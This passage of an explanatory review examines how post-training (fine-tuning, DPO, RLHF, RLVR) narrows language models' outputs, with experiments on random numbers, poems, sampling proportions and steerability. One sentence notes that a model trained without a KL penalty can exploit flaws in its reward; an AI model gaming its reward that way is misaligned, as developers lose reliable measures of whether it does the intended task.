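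The paper also states that the result holds with a KL penalty. But the penalty changes the objective, so ideal training would end at $\pi^*$, which keeps tied answers in their original ratio. Elsewhere, the paper more carefully describes the penalty as opposing the collapse. When λ is small, the penalty opposes it only weakly, and training may well stop before the penalty has much effect.

In one experiment, a simulated agent moved through a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 routes to goal A and 7 to goal B. The agent found both goals early on, but by the end it went to A almost every time, even though the training included a bonus for varied behaviour. Each rewarded route to A made the agent more likely to choose A again, so having more routes gave A an advantage. Similarly, a language model could come to favour an idea that can be phrased in many ways, because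 each phrasing can earn a reward.

They also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model, on puzzles for which every valid solution is known. After training with a standard algorithm, the model's samples covered between 10% and 32% of the valid solutions, depending on the type of puzzle. When the researchers divided each solution's reward by how often it came up, coverage rose to between 44% and 90%. This large increase doesn't prove that the feedback loop caused the original narrowness, because a bonus for rare solutions should increase coverage whatever the cause, and the comparison doesn't include the model before training.

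The KL penalty itself may also be partly responsible. *SAGE*, a method for training models to reason, is based on the observation that staying close to the starting model can concentrate learning on the strategies that model already used most. *SAGE* reshapes the penalty instead of removing it, because a model trained without one can exploit flaws in the reward.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

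Ties may also be less common than they look. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters show typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. This bias would result from long-standing findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process.

They use the base model's own probabilities as a measure of familiarity, since a base model learns to predict ordinary text. Leaving out random noise, the reward becomes

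$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\lambda}.$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both. Without the bias, they would keep their original ratio. With it, training raises their probabilities to a power greater than one, which exaggerates whatever lead the more familiar answer already had. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the power is 6. A 60/40 split then becomes

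$$\frac{0.6^6}{0.6^6+0.4^6}\approx 92\%$$

for the first answer and 8% for the second.

Raising probabilities to the same power could turn a slight favourite into a stock answer. Suppose a base model asked for a random number from 0 to 10 picks 7 in 14% of runs and each other number in 8.6%. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% increases the share of 7 to about 65%. These figures are invented, but the pattern matches West and Potts's random-number test.

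Zhang and colleagues checked for this bias in raters using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one large base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

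This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but some of that preference may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably also easier to predict. West and Potts had people compare poems, and their results suggest a weaker effect. A taste for the familiar should have made people like original poems less, but their preferences were almost unrelated to originality.

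The size of the effect on long answers is also doubtful. The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from probabilities per token. If the estimate applies to the average per token, the bias in a 100-token answer is divided by 100. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a λ of 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split would hardly change. Typicality bias could therefore explain a favourite number or a one-word answer much more easily than a favourite plot for a story.

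It also can't explain narrowing in RLVR, which involves no raters. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so any variety lost at that stage needs a different explanation.

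## Which training stage narrows the answers, and is good variety lost with the bad?

People initially blamed RLHF for mode collapse, partly because of a model that turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. Later experiments measured variety after each stage of training, and in the most detailed one, supervised fine-tuning removed the most. Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, but on most of the tests with checkable answers, the right answers also became more alike.

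### The model that never had RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Janus had found that text-davinci-002 gave a stock answer about bugs, and that its answers were hard to vary more generally. If Janus changed some words partway through an answer and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words come up more often, but a temperature of 1.4 made little difference and 1.9 produced incoherent text. When asked to report the roll of a fair die, the model favoured the highest number.

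Janus discussed this model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected. Then several sources told Janus that OpenAI hadn't trained the model with RLHF. OpenAI later explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

So a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning. But human ratings helped select text-davinci-002's training examples, many of which earlier tuned models had written. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned a narrowness that RLHF produced.

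Other researchers then compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which, unlike text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF. The RLHF model didn't favor 97 as text-davinci-002 had. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The researchers said they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggested that RLHF's KL penalty might even protect against collapse, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

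This small test measured only next-word probabilities. One reader replied that text-davinci-003's attempts at Japanese verse all read like greeting cards, while text-davinci-002 could easily change topic and form. The reader also pointed out that a model whose stories all end in a wedding may still have many likely options for each word along the way. The follow-up gives good reason to doubt that RLHF is the only cause, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF narrows the content of long answers.

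### How imitation narrows answers

Supervised fine-tuning can concentrate probability on one answer even though it has no reward to maximise. For each word in an example answer, training raises that word's score and lowers the scores of all alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*).

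Suppose four possible words have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the training example uses the third. Its score rises by 0.8 times the step size, while the others fall by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times that size. With a step size of 1, much larger than in real training, the probabilities become about 26, 22, 43 and 9%. The score changes shrink as the third word becomes more likely, but stop only when it has all the probability. If the example is "I like coffee", then "tea" loses probability along with words that would make no sense.

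This argument depends on the data having only one answer for each prompt. If the answer was "coffee" in 60% of the examples and "tea" in 40%, the training updates would cancel out once the model gave the words those same probabilities. Fine-tuning therefore tends to copy the variety of its examples, and it narrows a model's answers when the examples are less varied than what the model could already write.

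Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed that variety falls after this stage in several models. They attribute the drop both to training neglecting patterns that are rare in the examples and to the model losing some of what it had learned earlier.

### Following one base model through its training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for where variety disappears in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a version after each training stage. They tested one base model and 12 versions descended from it, all with 7 billion parameters.

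The versions belong to three training lines. In the reasoning line, the developers first fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, then used DPO and RLVR. The instruction line went through the same three stages, but its fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning. In the third line, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

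Karouzos and colleagues took prompts from 15 tests, generated 16 answers to each, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. They removed any written reasoning before measuring, so the figures describe only the final answers. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
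|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | -7 | 93% |

The first two lines used the same methods in the same order but lost their variety at different stages, so the choice of method can't fully explain where the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. Two teacher models with related training gave the model a narrow range of answers to imitate, and once it had learned to imitate them, DPO had little variety left to remove.

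The instruction line supports this more strongly than is apparent from the table. Its developers started from the fine-tuned reasoning model rather than the base model, and that model had only 38% of its variety left. Fine-tuning on the broader data raised that to 62%, so the method that had reduced variety also restored some of it when the examples changed.

Still, nobody trained two copies of the model that differed only in whether the data were narrow or broad. The two lines also differ in their starting point and in whether the examples contained reasoning. Some of the recovery could come from retraining a collapsed model on anything new. Both lines ended up with about the same amount of variety, so in this family the data seem to have affected when the variety disappeared more than how much was left.

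The 93% in the last row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of those models hadn't improved much. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. Training that changes a model only a little has less chance to narrow its answers. The main exception was a model trained for longer on code, which went from 1.6% to 66.5% on a coding test. Its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

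The experiment also doesn't settle the question about RLHF, because the reinforcement learning in the first two lines rewarded answers that a program could check. DPO, the closest method to RLHF in the table, had an effect that ranged from 4 to 23 points. DPO accounted for a larger share of the drop in another model family. In West and Potts's game of hide and seek, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model's score fell by 45 points after fine-tuning and by another 36 after DPO. Earlier studies cited by Karouzos and colleagues also differ, with one attributing narrower stories to DPO and another attributing narrower reasoning to fine-tuning. The most harmful stage probably varies with each developer's training recipe.

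### Whether written reasoning is to blame

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning models give similar answers because working through a problem first leads every run to the same conclusion. They made the models skip that step by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. They report that variety didn't recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is built into the models' weights.

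That description is fair for most of the tests. The average distance between answers on GSM8K was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it. But the detailed results show a large recovery in summarising. For Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it more than doubled for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

Without reasoning, the model also wrote worse summaries of Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred them to reference summaries 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% with reasoning. The extra variety may therefore have come mostly from poor summaries, and that kind of variety wouldn't be worth recovering. Even so, the claim that no variety came back is too strong.

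### The chat format

A more plausible cause is the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. These markers appear throughout post-training, so they could become a cue for the narrow style of answer the model learned there.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by giving five tuned models the same requests with and without the template. When they asked for a random news story 1,024 times, the answers with the template were overwhelmingly about science. Without it, the answers also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics. Across nine tasks, removing the template increased variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task.

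Replacing the chat template's markers with meaningless ones made only a modest difference, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept the answers narrower than a bare request did. Asking the model to be creative while using the template helped on some tasks, but the answers were usually still less varied than with a bare request.

Janus noticed something similar in 2022. Text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly spread random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, but this worked much less well when the same code appeared inside a chat. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time with fourteen models. Without the template, the models compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, as well as the usual river.

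The weights stayed the same in all of these tests, so tuning can't have erased the missing answers entirely. But a tuned model without its template may also stop behaving like an assistant. Yun and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The last column shows the average distance between stories written from the same prompt.

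| Format in training | Format in use | IFEval | GSM8K | Variety of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 30.9% | 39.4% | 0.42 |
| Template | Bare request | 16.5% | 23.9% | 0.55 |
| Bare request | Bare request | 31.4% | 43.6% | 0.53 |

Dropping the template from a model trained with it nearly halved the score for following instructions, to slightly below the untuned model's 18.0%. But the model trained without a template followed instructions as well as the model trained and used with one, and it kept most of the extra variety. The lower score in the middle row therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and use.

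This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model that scored low throughout. A real assistant also needs some way to separate its own words from the user's in a long conversation, and in these experiments even simple labels reduced variety.

### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

If a base model gives five different answers to a sum and a tuned model gives only one, the four lost answers were probably wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this kind of loss from a loss of good answers by measuring variety among all of a model's answers and then among only the right ones. If variety drops just as much among the right answers, the model has lost useful variety, but if the drop disappears there, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes.

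The table compares the base model with the finished instruction model on four of their tests. The last column is the drop among right answers divided by the drop among all answers. MBPP and HumanEval are tests of writing short programs.

| Test | All answers | Right answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
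| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives shares of 83.4% for IFEval, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure doesn't match the paper's table. It may be the share that came from removing wrong answers, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%.

The HumanEval result should also be read cautiously, because the base model solved only 14% of the problems even once in 16 attempts, leaving very few correct programs to compare. The difference between IFEval and HumanEval is large enough to show that the split depends on the task, but it doesn't show that tuning preserves the variety of correct programs.

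An average distance also doesn't measure how many answers are right. Shypula and colleagues found that tuned models can give a user more good variety overall because many more of their answers are good. That didn't happen on GSM8K. The base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and these amounted to roughly 1.7 different solutions. The finished reasoning model got about 15 right, but these amounted to only 1.3.

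Variety can help a model get a maths problem right, even when the user needs only one solution. A common technique, voting, is to run a problem many times and take the most frequent answer. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right in one attempt. The model whose correct solutions were twice as varied gained 15 percentage points from voting over 16 attempts, while the other gained 7. But voting works best when the wrong answers differ from one another, so varied correct solutions may only be a sign that the model's mistakes are varied too.

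### Better stories that vary less

Fiction has no answer key, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini compare the tuned models' stories with the base model's. The finished reasoning and instruction models each won more than 97% of the comparisons, but their stories were about 63% less varied. By a measure like the effective number of answers, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 different stories, while 16 from a tuned model were equivalent to 2.6.

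Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. After that stage alone, the instruction line's stories won 93.1% of comparisons and had about half the base model's variety. DPO and RLVR raised the win rate by another four points and cut the variety to 37% of the base model's. These later stages slightly help someone who wants one bedtime story, but they hurt a teacher who wants thirty different story openings for a class.

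The AI judge may overstate the improvement, because it could favour the polished style that other tuned models share. West and Potts's human judges didn't always prefer the tuned models' poems. The Olmo models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety in their stories, but those stories beat the base model's only about half the time, as expected if the writing hadn't improved. No model in the study both wrote much better stories and kept the original variety, so it remains unclear whether any training could do both.

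### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

RLVR gives every right answer the same reward, so any narrowing among right answers is a side effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this narrowing. Each problem has several solutions, and a program identifies which one a model found. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

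Their main measure is the chance that two right answers to the same problem are different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of right answers that use solution $c$, this chance is

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2.$$

Two solutions used equally often give a score of 50%, and a 90/10 split gives 18%. The calculation excludes wrong answers, so a model can't raise its score by making more varied mistakes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before this training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22. The researchers attribute the loss to the same feedback loop as Sinha and colleagues. They add that a solution that has become rare seldom comes up in training, so it has little chance of becoming common again.

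The researchers also tested seven leading assistants from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The effective number of solutions was below 1.5 for all of them, though some problems had hundreds. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all 128 networks correctly in all eight attempts, but the eight attempts at each network contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Because they tested only the finished assistants, the results don't show which training stage narrowed the answers.

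Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point within an answer where solutions are lost. They used number puzzles, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, because a program can list every solution. The table shows results for one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over the course of RLVR.

| Point in training | Right in one attempt | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
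|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

Before RLVR, the model found only 9.7% of the solutions, when it rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. Training first made many more solutions usable, raising the share to 33.7%, but the share then fell to 11.1%. Zhou and Li emphasise this fall, which is large, but the model still ended up far more accurate than before RLVR and found about as many solutions.

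The trained model could still produce most of the lost solutions, but it had mostly stopped starting them. When the researchers supplied only the first number and operation of a neglected type of solution, such as "4 ×", the model completed one of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to begin on its own. The biggest changes in probability also came before the first calculation, and the model had got better at finishing these solutions once they were started.

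RLVR doesn't always reduce variety. Zhou and Li found that the first calculation in Olmo 3's reasoning stayed varied from fine-tuning through the end of RLVR. This is compatible with the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found in the same model family, because they measured final answers and most of that loss had happened by the end of fine-tuning.

Narrowing may eventually harm accuracy. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) ran RLVR for a long time on Qwen and Phi models with five training recipes, two of which penalized moving away from an earlier distribution. In every case accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly. They argue that training concentrates on one strategy until the model no longer has enough strategies to solve varied problems. A version of training that kept several strategies in use avoided the drop, which supports their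 explanation. Their proof that collapse is nearly inevitable relies on strong assumptions about step sizes and answer lengths, so the experiments are a better guide to other training runs.

Much of the variety lost in training seems to bring very little gain in accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same maths problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

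This happened because the model trained mostly on problems it could already solve. It attempted each problem eight times per pass. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{256}$, which is 92% when $p$ is 1%. A problem that the model solves even once in eight attempts therefore has little to gain by this measure, but further training on it still concentrates probability on the favoured solution. By the last pass, 64.3% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight, up from 16.0% at the start.

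When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model solved more of the hard problems within 256 attempts than it had before RLVR. Ordinary RLVR also let the model solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but over the full run it lost more solvable problems than it gained.

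## Does the narrowing weaken instruction-following itself?

Developers accept some loss of variety because tuning makes models better at doing what users ask. But some requests call for something other than the model's usual answer, such as a poem that doesn't rhyme, a fair coin toss or the other side of an argument. On these requests, a narrowed model can follow instructions less well than its base model.

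### Poems that rhyme when asked not to

The best-known case comes from the early ChatGPT models. *Bits of Grass* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for unrhymed verse. Most of the poems rhymed and came in four-line stanzas. When told this and asked for a different structure, the models usually wrote more rhymed four-line stanzas.

The same models followed some other instructions about form very well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared about 5,700 poems by the models with about 3,700 by people. GPT-4's sonnets nearly always had exactly 14 lines, which made them more regular than the human ones. But when asked for a limerick, which normally has five lines, GPT-4 once wrote five four-line stanzas. About 60% of all its stanzas had four lines, compared with 17% of those by people.

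*‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, a writer's collection of abandoned poem drafts from 2022 to 2025, recalls that the base model, GPT-3, couldn't rhyme reliably and that its tuned successors "could only rhyme". Tuning made it easier to get a rhyming poem on request but harder to get an unrhymed one.

Raters' taste could have caused this. Rhyme is easy to hear, but good free verse is harder to judge, so raters may have favoured rhyme. Suppose the reward model scores rhymed poems 0.3 points higher whatever the prompt asks for, and the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. RLHF that fully optimises its objective would then multiply the odds of a rhyme by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^{3} \approx 20$. A model that rhymed in 10% of poems when told not to would now rhyme in 69%. This explanation is a guess, but the example shows how a mild preference could override an explicit instruction.

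The fault persisted in models released after the first ChatGPT models. For *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) collected about 15,000 poems from nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95% of the poems rhymed. When the prompt asked for unrhymed verse, 53% still rhymed, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. Only 4% of the poems by postwar poets in his historical sample rhymed.

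The 53% overstates outright disobedience, because the prompts for unrhymed verse also included requests for blank verse and for Whitman's style. A model that doesn't know blank verse is unrhymed fails for lack of knowledge, and every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse.

Heuser also compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and named instruction tuning as one cause of the habit of rhyming. He found no sign that the training data caused it, since poems that appeared in the data were no more likely to rhyme than poems that didn't. But he checked only literary collections, and a model may have learned more of its rhymes from greeting cards and song lyrics.

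*'The Fourth Truth Of Pain' Graveyard* says that good poetry returned in late 2024 and 2025. The writer credits models that reason before answering and the leading labs' deliberate work on mode collapse. This is one experienced user's judgement, and Heuser's models were mostly older. The problem has probably faded, but neither source measures how often the assistants of late 2026 rhyme when told not to.

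### Tossing a coin on request

Some instructions specify how often the model should give each answer. A user might write, "Answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%", and run the prompt many times. If the model gives A a probability of 70% each time, the random choice of words will produce A in about 70% of the runs, so the model doesn't need to remember its earlier answers.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o an instruction of this kind 200 times, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. The model's answers evidently depended on the instruction, but it responded as if asked for the likelier option.

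To measure such failures, the researchers used total variation distance. If $P(x)$ is the share of answers that are $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the share the user asked for, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4o said heads about 85% of the time. That is 35 points too many heads and 35 points too few tails, so the distance is $\frac12(0.35+0.35)=0.35$, meaning 35% of the answers would have to change to make the coin fair. A model that always said heads would have a distance of 0.5, and one that always picked the same number from five equally likely ones would have a distance of 0.8. Because of chance, a fair coin would typically have a distance of about 0.03 over 200 tosses.

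The researchers then compared three open base models with their tuned versions on five targets, including a fair coin and an even spread over five numbers. The table shows the average distance, with the rises calculated before rounding.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The base models were poor samplers too. Each missed by 0.30 or more on both targets with an uneven spread over five options. Tuning also didn't make every case worse. On the 70/30 target, it cut Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02, so the claim in the paper's title is too broad.

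The researchers also followed another model, OLMo 2, through its training. Its distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO added about the same amount. Mistral's tuned version, which its developer says had no RLHF, also got worse, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

The prompts could explain some of the gap, because the base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models saw none. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues took the difference between the tuned and base weights of Qwen2.5 and added it back to the base model in steps, using the same prompt each time. The distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it. Further training on code had no such effect, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained that way scored 0.168, slightly better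 than the base model.

Raising the temperature doesn't get the tuned models to produce the requested mix. Under the 70/30 instruction, GPT-4o's log-odds in favour of A were 14.75 instead of the correct $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. Temperature divides the log-odds, so the right mix would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. The log-odds were only 6.5 when the prompt left out the percentages, so asking for a mix made the model more certain of A.

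The tuned models could still produce the right proportions within a single answer. When asked for a list of 20 outcomes, GPT-4o missed its targets by only 0.03 on average. Its lists came out in nearly the same order each time, so the model was building a suitable list instead of drawing at random. Llama's tuned version came about as close to the targets as its base model, or slightly closer (0.06 against 0.08).

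A user who asked for a 70/30 mix and got 200 identical answers didn't get what they asked for, even though A is a permitted answer in every single run. Training doesn't correct this fault, possibly because a rater or program that grades one answer at a time has no reason to mark A down.

Researchers rely on this kind of instruction when they use language models to simulate opinion surveys. They describe a respondent's traits, such as age, race and party, and ask the model to answer as that person. In 57 of 100 combinations of respondent and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 runs. A description with six traits fits many people who disagree with one another, although each of them would mostly repeat their own answer. The simulated results differed from a real survey by 0.46 on average. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate the percentages instead, the difference was 0.22.

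Newer assistants differ widely in how often they repeat an answer. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 runs, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers and gave the most common one 11% of the time. Five assistants, including these two, were tested on the five targets and missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. Jang and colleagues didn't compare these five with matching base models, so the results can't show how much of this comes from tuning.

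### Adapting to one person's answers

People often want a model to adopt a particular view or style, and how well it does so is called its steerability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested one form of steerability in released Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. They gave each model a description of a task and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and had it predict the next answer.

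The tuned versions predicted significantly less accurately than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurately in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune models on. The researchers tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and counted the best one, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the losses. On general tests of knowledge and ability, tuning improved accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two.

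Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. On questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to under 2%. (These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily.) The tuned model chose the right answer almost as often as the base model but put far too much probability on its choices. It would therefore be almost as useful for getting one best guess, but much less useful for learning how the person might plausibly answer.

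Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models priors too strong for examples to override. In an invented example, a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the examples raise the log-odds of B by 2. B's probability rises to 83%. If a tuned model starts at 99% for A and 1% for B, the same increase in log-odds raises B to only 7%. The researchers didn't test this explanation against the others they proposed, which include too much training on tasks with a single right answer.

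### Taking the other side

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the cause, because each developer changes many things at once. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained their own models. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, depending on how comfortable they are with uncertainty. The researchers trained one copy of the model towards each end of each value, for a total of 12 copies.

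The researchers counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for each of two opposing principles when told to follow it. Before this training, 88% of new questions were steerable for Llama 3.1. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the trained side on essentially every question when it wasn't told which principle to follow. It usually chose that side even when the prompt told it to follow the opposite principle, so steerability fell to 0.9%. The same happened on questions about work and family, two subjects the researchers had left out of the training.

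A model could fail in this way because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, which the researchers call a "can't" failure, or because it can tell but still doesn't choose that answer, a "won't" failure. To separate the two, the researchers described one end of a value and asked the model only which answer expressed it. Llama's success at recognising both ends fell from 76% to 11%. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so by this test most of the failures were "can't" failures.

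That label may be too strong. A model that guessed at random would get both ends right 25% of the time, so a score of 11% suggests that Llama was giving its trained answer regardless of the question. Llama could still argue for the other view in writing. When the researchers removed the two options and told it to argue for the untrained side in its own words, an AI judge scored the answers 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. That was down from 6.28, but still on the requested side. The same models almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test.

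The researchers found support for this reading when they briefly trained the narrowed Llama models on the recognition questions, with correct answers for both ends. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side 90% of the time without steering. Knowledge that returns after so little training was probably never erased. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the training may partly have made the models more responsive to that kind of prompt.

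Recognition and steerability don't always change in the same direction. When the researchers repeated the experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%.

The DPO experiments matter most for the supposed trade-off. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 2, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time by default, yet its steerability stayed above 80%. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, which pushed the model much harder than the default required, steerability fell below 25%. So, at least in this setting, a developer can give a model a firm default without making it ignore instructions to depart from it.

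Dierking and colleagues make clear that these results don't describe deployed assistants. They deliberately trained each model towards one side of one value, while a real developer mixes many goals and includes plenty of examples where the user's instruction decides the answer. Before the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant that could follow either side well. The experiment shows what one-sided training can do, and gives developers a reason to test steerability as well as default behaviour.

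### Which requests gain and which suffer

The table compares tuned models with their base models on different kinds of request, except in the last row, which compares models before and after the one-sided training.

| Request | Effect of tuning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do a stated task within explicit limits, such as a maximum length | Clearly better | Strong |
| List outcomes in stated proportions within one answer | Similar or slightly better | Limited; one small model |
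| Write verse that rhymes | Better in early ChatGPT models | Limited; users' reports |
| Write verse that doesn't rhyme | Worse in early ChatGPT models, probably less so now | Moderate that the fault existed, weaker that tuning caused it |
| Give each answer a stated share of the time over many runs | Worse on average | Fairly strong for small open models |
| Predict one person's answers from examples | Often worse, and too confident | Fairly strong for three model families |
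| Take the side opposite to the trained one | Much worse after heavy one-sided training | Strong in the experiment, unknown for deployed assistants |

Narrowing helps a model follow instructions when a grader can see success in a single answer and the right answer is close to what the model already tends to produce. Most requests to an assistant are of this kind, which is why raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. It does harm when success shows only over many runs, or when a request requires the model to depart from a strong default. In those cases variety and instruction-following decline together, so restoring some of the variety could make a model follow instructions better.

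## Can the faults be reduced without losing helpfulness?

Users can recover some variety in answers by changing the prompt, and developers can preserve more of it by changing the training. Both usually reduce quality or relevance, though often not by much. Misplaced hedging needs different fixes, which mostly don't reduce repetition.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that raters prefer familiar text, also propose a prompt that works around the problem. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. A request for a story about a bear might become:

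> Write five short stories about a bear and give the probability of each. Pick them at random from all the stories you could write.

The reasoning is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for a range of jokes, it is a list of different ones. A user who wants stranger answers can ask for only those with a probability below 10%.

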